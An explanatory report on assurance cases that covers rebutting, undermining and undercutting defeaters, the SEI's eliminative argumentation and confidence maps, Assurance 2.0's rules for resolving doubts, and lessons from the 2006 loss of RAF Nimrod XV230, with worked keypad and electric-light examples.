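# Defeaters and eliminative argumentation in assurance cases

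## What an assurance case is and how one can be wrong

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases, and in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose them for the most capable AI systems too.

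A defeater is a stated reason why some part of such an argument could be wrong. Two methods make defeaters a formal part of an assurance case. Eliminative argumentation supports a claim by listing the reasons it could be false and showing that none of them holds. Assurance 2.0 requires a positive argument in which each defeater is either refuted or openly accepted as a remaining doubt. Both methods respond to weaknesses in ordinary assurance cases. These weaknesses are easiest to see in a small case.

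### The parts of a case

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare an assurance case to a court case. Fingerprints and witness statements don't prove a charge until a lawyer argues how they bear on it. Likewise, test results don't establish that a system is safe until someone argues how they support that claim. All three researchers worked at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

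Their later paper has a conveniently small example. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, take a medical device whose operator types in the settings on a keypad, and sketch the part of its assurance case that deals with typing mistakes. At the top stands a claim: the design of the keypad keeps entry errors under control. (In a complete case the top claim would concern the whole device, and this one would sit some way below it.) Under it come three subclaims, one for each way in which the designers think a keypad could produce a wrong entry:

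- people seldom press two keys at once by accident;
- the markings on the keys are unambiguous;
- a single press seldom registers twice, a fault that engineers call key bounce.

The evidence is at the bottom of the case. Two items support the claim about markings: a design review in which experts found no ambiguities, and usage logs that show no user errors.

Each reasoning step between these levels depends on a rule that the diagram usually omits. The step from the three subclaims to the top claim needs something like "if the designers have dealt with every keypad error they identified, then entry errors are under control". Writing this rule out makes its weakness easy to see, because the designers may have missed an error. The steps from evidence to subclaims also depend on rules, such as "if a review finds no ambiguity in the markings, then they are unambiguous".

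Engineers commonly draw such arguments in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), invented by Tim Kelly of the University of York, shows claims as rectangles, lines of argument as parallelograms and evidence as circles, with arrows that a reader can take to mean "because". Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) uses much the same tree, with "claim" for GSN's "goal" and "argument" for GSN's "strategy". Explicit arguments are older than either notation. In *Assurance 2.0*, the manifesto of the method of that name, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) date them to the 1970s and the idea of organising them around claims to the 1990s.

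### Confirmation bias and the loss of Nimrod XV230

Every box in the keypad diagram counts in favour of the keypad. The diagram shows that experts reviewed the markings, but not what concern the review was meant to resolve, or whether anyone asked if the trial participants resembled the device's intended users.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret information in a way that strengthens what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a natural concern with assurance cases, since the people who write a case set out to support the system. It can happen without dishonesty. A team that starts from the claim "the system is safe" and has to fill in the supporting claims and evidence will look for material that fits, such as a passed test. An odd reading, or an incident on a sister system, has no obvious place in the case unless somebody asks which claim it contradicts.

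The same habit makes weak evidence look strong. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a team needs to show that its test oracle, which judges whether a test has passed, is sound. As evidence, the team says it validated the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of the system. A critic then asks whether the requirements have changed since. If they have, an oracle that misjudges the new requirements would have produced the same good record, so the record doesn't help distinguish a sound oracle from an unsound one. Bloomfield and Rushby think competent outside reviewers are a good defence against this, but such reviewers typically examine the case only occasionally, and mostly when it is nearly finished.

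The best-known example of this concern is a British military accident. On 2 September 2006, the RAF's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled from a tanker over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) reports that the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, and that another pilot saw the aircraft explode six minutes after the warning. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

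Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led a two-year inquiry for the Secretary of State for Defence and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had written the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team had carried out the third, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care in this work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss, according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

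Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became what Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes as a documentary exercise rather than an analytical one. According to the executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but at the handover meetings it gave its customer the impression that the task was complete. The fatal hazard, fire from the hot-air ducting (H73), was among those BAE Systems had neither closed nor classified. The ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed the work off without having read any of the BAE Systems reports. Army Technology reported that the leader of the ministry's team said afterwards that the possibility of an explosion in that bay had been recorded as "improbable" and should have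 had a higher grade, which would have called for further action.

Contrary evidence also emerged in November 2004, some months before the safety case was finished, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases, including excessive length, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The eleventh, which matters most here, is that safety case writers argued that a platform was safe when they should have examined why hazards might make it unsafe. Haddon-Cave called the results "self-fulfilling prophesies". He gave the same warning about GSN, where the top box already contains the answer. He considered safety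 cases invaluable, but he wanted the armed services to write them in-house and call them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety.

The Nimrod case partly supports a diagnosis of confirmation bias. The "safe anyway" assumption is close to a textbook instance. But Haddon-Cave also found rushed work, unread reports, a supplier that concealed how much it had left undone, and years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. Any of these could have spoiled a safety case, even one begun with proper scepticism. Somebody had also recorded the fatal doubt, as H73 on the list, but nobody with the authority to insist on a proper answer made sure it had one before the safety case was signed off. A method that only encourages people to record doubts might therefore not have saved XV230. It would also have needed a rule about what must happen to a doubt once it is recorded.

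### Three kinds of defeater

The arguments in assurance cases are what philosophers call defeasible, meaning that the premises give good reason to accept the conclusion but new information can still overturn it. Goodenough and colleagues write the general form as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The list ends in dots because nobody ever has a complete list of exceptions, just as no hazard analysis finds every hazard.

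Defeaters differ in which part of an argument they attack. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The argument relies on the rule that birds can fly.

If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, that is a rebutting defeater, a reason why the claim that Tweety can fly is false. Tweety is still a bird but cannot fly.

Suppose instead that Tweety is a bat. This is an undermining defeater, a reason why the evidence is not valid, because the argument started from the premise that Tweety is a bird. The claim that Tweety can fly may well be true, since bats fly, but this argument no longer supports it.

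Or suppose that Tweety's species can fly, but Tweety is very young. This is an undercutting defeater, a reason why the conclusion may not follow even though the premises are true. Tweety may or may not be able to fly yet, so we can't conclude that it flies just from knowing that it is a bird.

The same three kinds turn up in the keypad case, around the subclaim that the markings are unambiguous.

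| Kind | What it attacks | Keypad example | If the defeater is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Experts find markings that users could read in two ways | The claim is false |
| Undermining | The evidence | The experts reviewed an older design, not the current one | The review gives no support, though the claim may be true |
| Undercutting | The reasoning step | The logs show no errors, but too few people tried the keypad to meet every confusing situation | The claim may be true or false, and the logs cannot decide it |

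Rebutting and undercutting defeaters are easy to confuse because both cast doubt on the conclusion. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish them with a second example, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, that rebuts the argument because the conclusion is false. If both his parents were foreigners without settled status in Bermuda when he was born, that only undercuts the argument. His birth there did not make him British, but he could still have become a citizen later by living in Britain and applying.

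The argument from the Nimrod's flying record is open to this last kind of doubt. The type had flown for 30 years, but engineers had fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment only in about 1989, the aircraft were ageing, and the RAF had been flying them harder since the late 1990s. The inference from "it has been safe" to "it is safe" could therefore fail even if the premise was true.

Someone checking a case needs to know where to look for defeaters more than how to classify them exactly. Goodenough and colleagues note that any unresolved reason for doubt counts as a defeater, because it lowers confidence in the argument even if it doesn't prove the claim false. The three kinds of defeater give the checker a question to ask about each part of the case: what would make this claim false, what would make this evidence invalid, and when would this rule not hold?

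The vocabulary comes from philosophy. In his work on defeasible reasoning, John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which attack a conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which attack the inference that leads to it. Researchers at the SEI took the third kind, undermining defeaters, from the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken.

Other writers on assurance use these terms differently, which causes confusion. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise only two kinds of defeat: rebutting, when there is evidence against a claim, and undercutting, when the evidence for it is inadequate to justify the confidence required. Their "undercutting" therefore includes much of what the SEI calls undermining. For example, the Assurance 2.0 manifesto uses "undercutting" for an oracle that a team validated only against the previous version of a system, whereas the SEI uses "undermining" for the nearly identical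 complaint that the experts reviewed an old keypad design. Both would call it undercutting if a team ran sound tests but too few of them. From here on, this report uses the SEI meanings, in which undermining concerns whether the evidence is valid and undercutting concerns what follows from it.

Pollock's distinction helps people find doubts, but it does not explain why removing them should give anyone confidence in a claim. To explain this, Goodenough and colleagues use the principle of eliminative induction, which the English philosopher Francis Bacon first proposed and L. Jonathan Cohen developed in the twentieth century. On this view, a hypothesis earns belief as people identify reasons for doubting it and then show that those reasons do not hold. Passing more tests adds no support unless the tests rule out reasons for doubt.

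## Building a safety argument by eliminating doubts

Goodenough and colleagues turned Bacon's principle into a procedure for writing assurance cases, which the SEI later called eliminative argumentation. An engineer who follows it takes these steps:

1. State the claim.
2. List counterexamples, meaning anything that would show the claim to be false (rebutting defeaters).
3. Write out the inference rule behind the claim, which a conventional case leaves unstated.
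4. List the conditions under which that rule would fail (undercutting defeaters).
5. For each counterexample, choose evidence or a further claim that would rule it out.
6. List the reasons why that evidence might not be valid (undermining defeaters).
7. Treat every new doubt in the same way, until nobody can raise another credible one.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe eliminative argumentation as an attempt to refute the statement that a system is unsafe, whereas a conventional case is an attempt to confirm that it is safe.

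Goodenough and colleagues find it illuminating to list the defeaters for a claim before considering how to remove them. The list then determines how the argument develops, and a reviewer can add a missing counterexample or ask for clearer wording while the argument is still being written. A team that starts from its existing test reports instead is more likely to produce the one-sided case that worried Haddon-Cave.

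In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues separate justification for a claim from justification for *believing* it. The argument and its evidence justify the claim, and eliminating defeaters justifies believing it. They kept the two in separate diagrams, an ordinary assurance case and a "confidence case" beside it. A year later they put claims and doubts into one diagram, the confidence map.

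### The keypad case as a confidence map

A confidence map is a tree with four kinds of box. Claims are in plain rectangles, inference rules are in green rectangles, and evidence has its own kind of box. Defeaters are in red octagons labeled R (rebutting), UC (undercutting) or UM (undermining).

A wording convention makes the map readable as ordinary sentences. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless" because they state an exception to a claim or a rule, as in "The markings are unambiguous, *unless* an analysis of the design reveals ambiguities." Undermining defeaters begin with "But" because they dispute something the case presents as fact, as in "The review found no ambiguities, *but* the reviewers had an old design."

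The top claim in the keypad map is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. Three rebutting defeaters are attached to it. Each negates a subclaim from the conventional case and describes how someone would recognise the problem. For example, the defeater about markings is that different users interpret them differently. The original subclaims appear below the defeaters. "The keypad markings are unambiguous" is included because, if true, it would remove the defeater about markings. Readers of the conventional diagram had to guess why the designers had chosen these three subclaims.

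The inference rule that the conventional diagram omits appears next to the defeaters. The rule's undercutting defeater is that the designers may not have identified every relevant keypad error.

No test result can remove a doubt of this kind. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) concede in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* that listing doubts does not by itself cure confirmation bias. Listing them changes the question from whether the subclaims fully support the claim to whether the team has found all the doubts. They discuss a similar worry about whether a list of the ways a component can fail is complete, and suggest arguing that experienced people compiled it systematically. They expect some doubt to remain even then, and want the team to report it as a risk.

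Goodenough and colleagues then develop one branch in detail, under the claim that the markings are unambiguous. They give this claim two rebutting defeaters: experts who analyse the design could find ambiguities, and users could make errors because they misread the keys. They answer both with the design review and the usage logs from the conventional case.

The conventional case ends at this point. In the confidence map, each piece of evidence and each inference rule acquires defeaters of its own.

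| Defeater at the end of a branch | What it attacks | Status | Reason given in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| But the experts did not review the current design | The review results | Eliminated | None |
| Unless the review process was deficient | The step from the review to the claim | Eliminated | The review followed accepted practice for reviewing user interfaces |
| But someone recorded the logs inaccurately | The logs | Eliminated | None |
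| Unless there were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | The step from the logs to the claim | Eliminated | None |
| Unless the users were atypical | The step from the logs to the claim | Open | |
| Unless the conditions of use were atypical | The step from the logs to the claim | Open | |

A shaded circle under a box ends the branch and means that the writers see no further credible doubt there. For instance, under the defeater about a deficient review, they put the claim that the review followed accepted practice, followed by a circle because they do not doubt that claim.

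The two open defeaters concern the users and the conditions. If everyone in the trial was a trained nurse working in good light, the logs could be accurate and still show little about how a patient would read the same keys at night. To close these doubts, the team needs more argument and evidence, such as a comparison between the people in the trial and the people who will use the device. Until then, Goodenough and colleagues record four of the six defeaters as eliminated, and they focus more on the two that remain than on the total.

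Both defeaters on the review side of the example have been eliminated, so the review seems to establish the claim without the logs. Yet doubts about the logs still count against the claim, probably because user errors caused by the markings would refute it whatever the experts had concluded, so the team has to address that possibility too. In 2013, Goodenough and colleagues had not settled how two independent lines of evidence combine, and were still investigating why an argument with two such lines seems to give more confidence than an argument with one.

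### What a passed test is worth

Goodenough and colleagues call a successful test "meaningless" by itself. A small example from the 2012 report makes this claim plausible, even though engineers run tests to gain confidence.

Goodenough and colleagues imagine a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains a gross error, meaning one that makes the block fail every time it runs. There are four doubts about this claim, one for each block. A tester runs a single test, which passes through blocks 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds, eliminating three of the doubts. Repeating that test a hundred times would not eliminate the doubt about block 3, because the test never runs that block. A successful test that runs block 3 would.

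The success of the test is also open to doubt. The oracle may have wrongly judged it a pass, the tester may have run it on an earlier version of the program, or the coverage tool may have incorrectly recorded which blocks ran. Any of these would undermine the result for the three blocks that the test did cover.

The two inference rules in this example differ in strength. The rule "If every block has run successfully once, then no block contains a gross error" always holds, because it follows from the definition of a gross error. The rule "If no block contains a gross error, then the program contains none" can fail, because the analyst may have missed a block. Writing out both rules makes it clear that the second one needs checking.

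A claim about how often a system fails might have the defeater that testers have seen failures in 15,000 tests. A run of 15,000 successful tests eliminates it. By the same reasoning, according to Goodenough and colleagues, another 15,000 successes add no confidence, because there is no doubt left to remove. The longer run is better evidence of a low failure rate, as a statistician would point out, but it supports a stricter claim. The team would have to state that claim and give it its own defeater before the extra tests could add confidence.

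Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, applies the method to static analysis, in which a tool checks code without running it. The claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, which he defines as failing less than once in a thousand demands, with 99% statistical certainty. The evidence is that the analysis found no coding errors. He lists four reasons why this evidence might be invalid:

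- the tool cannot detect some errors;
- the engineers used the tool incorrectly;
- the people who checked its warnings overlooked a real error;
- the engineers did not run it on all the code.

If the team eliminates all four, the evidence is valid, but it still does not establish the claim, because static analysis does not find timing errors, confusing user interfaces or mistakes in the specification. Goodenough points out that people call evidence "strong" to mean either that it is trustworthy or that a lot follows from it. A clean static analysis can be trustworthy even when little follows from it, and a diagram that merely connects the result to the claim does not show the difference.

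Even a mathematical proof leaves doubts to eliminate. In *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, Goodenough and Weinstock (2015) consider a proof that an unauthenticated user cannot start an engine. The proof could contain a bug. Even if it is correct, its model might not match the engine, or its theorem might not quite express the property the engineers care about.

In their other example, two sides of a physical triangle measure 3 and 4 and meet at a right angle, and the claim is that the third side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. Pythagoras's theorem gives exactly 5, but the two measured sides are accurate only to within 0.02, and the angle to within one degree. When Goodenough and Weinstock carry these errors through the calculation, they find that the third side is only within 0.05 of 5 at the same confidence. The claim fails even though the proof is valid, because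 the real triangle may differ too much from the ideal one.

A defeater may turn out to be true, as it does here. In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues saw only two responses to a true defeater. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, the team can fix the system, or restrict the claim to temperatures above freezing and tell users about the limit. The restricted claim still needs work, because a warning protects only the people who follow it.

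Goodenough later added other responses to contrary evidence. The team can challenge the evidence, for example by showing that a reported error was not an error. It can also accept the evidence and lower its confidence, either by adding a defeater or by reopening one it had eliminated. Sometimes the team need not change the argument, because the evidence only confirms a doubt that the case already lists as open.

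### How the notation has changed

The SEI published its report on eliminative argumentation in 2015, and industry took up the method. BlackBerry QNX, for example, used it for the 2018 certification of its operating system. The notation has since become less strict.

Diemert and colleagues, who include two of the three original SEI researchers, prefer to say that a team "resolves" a doubt, meaning that it reduces the doubt to a level it can accept. They chose the word because complete elimination is often impossible. They also replace the single shaded circle with marks that record why a branch ends:

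- "OK" for evidence that the team has and accepts without further doubt;
- "Res" for a doubt that the team accepts as residual;
- "UNA" for evidence that is not yet available;
- "UND" for a part that nobody has developed.

The introductory example is a forecast of snow in Vancouver. One defeater is that the temperature might not fall far enough, and the evidence against it is marked "OK". Another is that the air might be too dry, and the reply is that a storm is approaching over the Pacific. But the wind could change, or the storm might not reach the city. The case offers evidence against both possibilities, but each piece leaves a doubt, marked "Res". Readers can quickly see from these marks that the writers consider the temperature settled and the storm less so, whereas the older circle could only show that a branch had ended.

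Other changes bring the method closer to a conventional case. In the original form, a claim could rest only on eliminating defeaters, but Diemert and colleagues also allow subclaims, because complex claims are easier to argue in parts. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, also uses strategy boxes, which the SEI's notation lacked, and lets writers leave an inference rule implicit if they think the step is obvious. This is convenient, but it can hide doubts about the rule, since the keypad rule also looked obvious until Goodenough and colleagues wrote it down.

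The order of work has also changed. In Diemert's account of the whole process, a team first builds an argument from claims and evidence, and people raise defeaters against it in a later evaluation phase. He expects teams to move back and forth between the phases, but a team that works this way will still have chosen much of its evidence before anyone writes down a doubt, which the SEI procedure was meant to prevent.

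### When to stop

If every answer to a doubt can itself be doubted, the procedure has no natural end. Goodenough and colleagues accept this and say that most people find it disturbing at first. They reply that all safety cases are in the same position. New information can always force a revision, and every team decides at some point that it has looked hard enough. Eliminative argumentation makes that decision visible so other people can review it.

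The reply works against the charge of infinite regress. A conventional keypad case stops at the logs without a stated reason, so it hardly solves the problem. But the reply leaves open where a team should stop. Goodenough and colleagues propose stopping when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubts are credible, that is, when more work on the argument would not increase confidence.

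The second half of this rule is not an independent test. In this method, confidence grows only when someone eliminates a doubt, so "more work would not increase confidence" means only that the writers have no credible doubts left to eliminate. If two engineers disagree about whether a doubt is credible, they can't use the rule to settle it.

In the 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues use a somewhat different standard, saying that the best anyone can hope for is to identify as many defeaters as is "reasonable and practicable". This takes effort into account, as safety engineers already do when they reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Neither standard comes with a threshold, and the two can lead to different decisions. The doubt about atypical users is plainly credible, so under the 2013 rule that branch of the argument would continue, but a trial with a wider group of users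 might cost more than a manufacturer thinks reasonable.

The keypad map, for example, lists four defeaters as eliminated but gives a reason for only one. Comparing two version numbers could have shown whether the experts reviewed the current design, but the map does not record that anyone did this. Nor does it record how many user trials there were, or why that number was enough. The map is an illustration in a four-page paper, so it would be unfair to expect complete records. But in a real case, the circle would look the same whether an engineer had checked the point or simply felt sure of it. The Nimrod team also closed a doubt by judgement when it rated hazard H73 "Tolerable", and a circle under H73 would have looked the same as any other.

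So the stopping rule is a judgement, and the benefit of the method is that it gives the judgement a specific place in the diagram. A reviewer can point to the circle under "too few trials" and ask how many there were. This is an improvement on a diagram that omits the question, but only if a reviewer asks it. Practitioners seem to want a firmer rule. Diemert interviewed 19 people who work with assurance cases, and his requirements for a new way of assessing confidence include stopping criteria.

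Open doubts raise a similar problem. Goodenough and colleagues leave the team to decide whether the remaining doubts deserve more effort, and nothing in their procedure prevents the team from going ahead without answering the questions about users and conditions. Diemert and colleagues let a team mark a doubt as residual without further argument. They consider it impractical to demand zero residual doubt, since real systems almost always have some.

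Assurance 2.0 has a stricter rule. Bloomfield and colleagues treat any part of a case with an uninvestigated doubt as unsupported, and the loss of support passes up the tree to the top claim, leaving the case incomplete. A team may still accept the doubt as a residual risk, but it has to explain in writing why the risk is tolerable, given the likelihood and severity of the harm. Under this rule the keypad case would remain unfinished until someone investigated the atypical users or wrote that explanation. Accepting the risk would still take judgement, but a reviewer could examine the reasons as well as the decision.

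## Adding defeaters to a positive safety case

In Assurance 2.0, a team argues directly that its system is safe, and people attach doubts to that argument as they think of them. Eliminative argumentation set out to replace direct arguments of this kind. Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, devised Assurance 2.0. In May 2024, they and Kate Netkachova, of the consultancy Adelard, described its treatment of defeaters in detail.

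Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished case to justify its conclusion indefeasibly, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they explain that an argument that falls short must have a gap or an error, and the gap may conceal a safety flaw. They also use indefeasibility to decide when to stop work, so somebody still has to judge which doubts are credible, as in eliminative argumentation.

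### Five kinds of reasoning step

GSN and CAE let engineers connect claims more or less as they like. Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, which Bloomfield and Rushby call blocks. The keypad case might use them like this:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "Entry errors are under control" could become "a trained user enters a wrong setting less than once in 10,000 attempts".
- Decomposition divides a claim over a list, such as double presses, confusing markings and key bounce.
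- Substitution connects a claim about one thing to a claim about another. A team that tested a prototype needs this step to say anything about the keypad it will sell.
- Calculation works out the figure in one claim from figures in others, for example a total error rate from the rate for each kind of error.
- Evidence incorporation connects a piece of evidence to a claim about what it measured, such as "the review found no ambiguities".

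Each block has a written justification, and most also have a sideclaim that states the condition under which the step holds. In the keypad decomposition, the sideclaim would be that the three listed errors are the only ones that matter. It is a claim like any other and needs its own support. Logically, a block then has the form

*if the sideclaim and all the subclaims are true, then the parent claim is true.*

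Bloomfield and colleagues want the subclaims to guarantee the parent claim. If the subclaims only make it likely, something is missing, and the team should either find it or record the gap as an accepted risk. The team therefore has to turn each exception it can think of into a claim it can defend.

Evidence normally needs two blocks. An evidence incorporation block supports a claim about what the evidence measured, and a substitution block above it supports a claim about what the measurement means. Bloomfield and Rushby show why the difference matters with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Because these figures came only from planes that had survived, they showed that a plane can survive heavy damage to the fuselage,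 and Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. The count of holes was correct, but the step from "heavily damaged" to "most in need of armour" depended on an unstated sideclaim that the planes that returned resembled those that did not.

### The life of a doubt

The keypad case left open the doubt that the people in the user trial might have been atypical. In Clarissa/ASCE, the software for Assurance 2.0, a reviewer records a doubt like this by adding a red oval to the diagram and pointing it at the suspect part. The target can be a claim, a reasoning step, an item of evidence or another defeater. The wording can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here".

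Adding the oval removes support from the claim that the markings are unambiguous and from every claim above it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI, adds that any probabilities already assigned to these claims are meaningless until the defeater is resolved.

The design review was a separate line of evidence for the markings claim, but it does not make up for an unanswered doubt about the usage logs. Goodenough and colleagues had not settled how to combine two such lines. Bloomfield and colleagues require both to succeed, since otherwise the team could develop one and include the other only for show. The doubt about the logs therefore blocks the claim even if the review was faultless, which gives the team an odd incentive to leave the logs out.

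The team then investigates the doubt by replacing its vague wording with a specific statement, such as "everyone in the trial was a trained nurse, but patients will also use the device", and building a subcase under that statement with its own claims and evidence. If developers and reviewers disagree about the doubt, each side can build its own subcase. The investigation can end in three ways.

If the records show that a third of the people in the trial were patients, the team has refuted the defeater, and the markings claim recovers its earlier value. The defeater and its subcase can stay in the file as commentary for later engineers who have the same worry, and the software can hide them. A refutation has to bring in something new because, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, answering "not A" with "not not A" only leads back to A.

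If the trial did include only nurses, the defeater is sustained and the team has to change something. It could run a trial with patients, restrict the device to hospital staff or redesign the keys. When a defeater exposes a flaw in the system, the team could also add a monitor that detects the dangerous condition during operation. After making the change, the team marks the defeater "addressed", which turns it into a comment. The comment describes a problem that the case no longer has, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise adding a note on what was wrong and how the team fixed it.

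The remaining option is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Perhaps the trial left out people with a rare eye condition, and the team can explain in writing why the risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, sort such risks into three levels. A team can't accept significant risks and has to address them. It can accept minor risks while their number stays manageable. For instance, a program that checks code may raise alarms that only a fallible human can dismiss, and a team might accept ten of those but not a hundred. Negligible risks aren't a concern even in large numbers.

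Under these rules, the Nimrod safety case would have remained unfinished if somebody had entered its open hazards as defeaters. The ministry would also have had to justify in writing its "Tolerable" rating for the fatal hazard.

But the rules also leave two easy ways to clear a doubt. The first is to accept it as a residual doubt, which counts as false when the top claim is assessed, just as a refuted doubt does. The top claim can therefore come out true whether the team has refuted every doubt or accepted many of them, and a reader has to check the list of residual doubts to tell which. The second is to mark a defeater "addressed" by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby find it tedious to refute every defeater in full, so once a team is satisfied that a defeater fails, they let it leave the refutation unfinished and add an explanation.

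Much then depends on the quality of that explanation. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard record for each defeater, includes a field for why the defeater was included or dismissed. Recording these reasons is most useful for dismissals, because reviewers can then audit them. Another field lists the assumptions behind the judgement, such as how representative the data are, so that people know to reopen the question if circumstances change.

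### True, false and unsupported

Before defeaters were added, the software needed only two values for a claim, true and unsupported. A claim is unsupported if the case has not established it, though it may still be true. Refuting a claim requires a third value, false.

A defeater's role in the argument also depends on its kind. The doubt about the trial users is an exploratory defeater, which gives a reason to question the markings claim without asserting the opposite. It plays no part in the argument once the team has resolved it. An exact defeater is the strict negation of the claim it points to. "The markings are ambiguous" is an exact defeater of "the markings are unambiguous", so refuting it establishes the claim. An exact defeater stays in the argument as a permanent reasoning step and replaces any other support the claim had. The software does not interpret the wording of claims, so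 the user has to mark a defeater as exact.

The table gives the main rules that Bloomfield and colleagues published. A disjunctive block is a decomposition whose subclaims are joined by "or" instead of "and".

| Kind of claim | True when | False when | Unsupported when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests on an ordinary block | The sideclaim and all subclaims are true | Never | Any of them is false or unsupported |
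| Rests on a disjunctive block | The sideclaim and at least one subclaim are true | Never | In all other cases |
| States what evidence means | The evidence strongly favours it | The evidence strongly contradicts it | The evidence tells us little either way |
| Has an exploratory defeater | The defeater is false and the rest of the case makes the claim true | The defeater is false and the rest of the case makes the claim false | The defeater is true or unsupported |
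| Has an exact defeater | The defeater is false | The defeater is true | The defeater is unsupported |

Bloomfield and colleagues use confirmation measures to judge how strongly evidence favours a claim. These measures compare, for example, how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. At the bottom of the tree, a justified assumption counts as true and a claim with nothing under it counts as unsupported.

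A sustained exploratory defeater makes a claim unsupported rather than false because it may not disprove the claim. For example, a trial with only nurses provides no evidence about whether patients would misread the keys. An unfinished investigation also leaves the claim unsupported, so the team needs to check the defeater's own value. The team has to repair the case or the system if the defeater is true, or finish investigating if it is unsupported.

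The two entries read "never" because a false subclaim doesn't show that the parent claim is false. Inferring that it does would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which concludes "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A". Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps and the case argues that if both pumps work, the reactor stays cool. If one pump breaks, the reactor may still stay cool, because one pump may be enough. The argument has failed, so the claim that the reactor stays cool is unsupported, but it hasn't been shown to be false.

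The inference would be sound if the parent claim were true exactly when all its subclaims were true. For example, a light with one bulb, one switch and one wire fails if any of them fails. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this exception, but the software cannot detect it without interpreting the claims, so they advise rewriting that part of the case with an exact defeater.

### The electric light

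Bloomfield and colleagues apply the rules to a small case with two levels of defeaters. An electrician has installed a light, and the top claim is that the light is OK. A decomposition block divides this into three subclaims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK. Its sideclaim is that nothing else needs considering. If the team has established all three subclaims and the sideclaim, the top claim is true.

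Someone now attaches an exploratory defeater to the sideclaim, arguing that the three subclaims are not enough because a light that works today may soon fail. A disjunctive block under the defeater lists three possibilities: the bulb works now but will wear out, the switch works now but may soon fail, or the wiring works now but may soon fail. Any one of these would sustain the defeater.

The doubt about the bulb looks like a false alarm, because the installation uses only long-life bulbs. To refute it, the team attaches an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life". This claim is supported if the bulb is an LED or if it is labeled as lasting 10,000 hours. The team joins these alternatives with "or" because the case is a template for many installations, each of which needs only one of them. Bloomfield and colleagues know of no other good use for "or" in a positive argument.

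In this installation the bulb is an LED. The values follow from the bottom upward:

1. "The bulb is an LED" is true, because the evidence is there.
2. "The bulb has a long life" is true, because one of its two alternatives is true.
3. "The bulb works now but will wear out" is false, because its exact defeater is true.
4. The possibilities about the switch and the wiring are unsupported, because nobody has developed them.
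5. The exploratory defeater, "the three subclaims are not enough", is unsupported, because none of its three possibilities is true.
6. The sideclaim is unsupported, because its defeater is unsupported.
7. "The light is OK" is unsupported, because the sideclaim is unsupported.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the original case overlooked future failure. They would add a concretion block that defines "OK" as working now and continuing to work for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. One branch below it would cover the present and another the future. Most of the material under the defeater could move into the future branch, with its three possible failures rewritten as positive claims joined by "and".

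The calculation does not show that the worry about the future is justified. The top claim lost its support as soon as someone attached the defeater, regardless of the evidence about the LED. People recognised the gap by thinking about what "OK" ought to mean. Bloomfield and colleagues more or less concede this when they say that in practice they would skip the subcase and assume that the light could fail in the near future. The defeater would then be true instead of unsupported, and the top claim would have the same value as before. The rules prevent anyone from finishing the case while ignoring the doubt, but they do not help anyone decide how serious it is.

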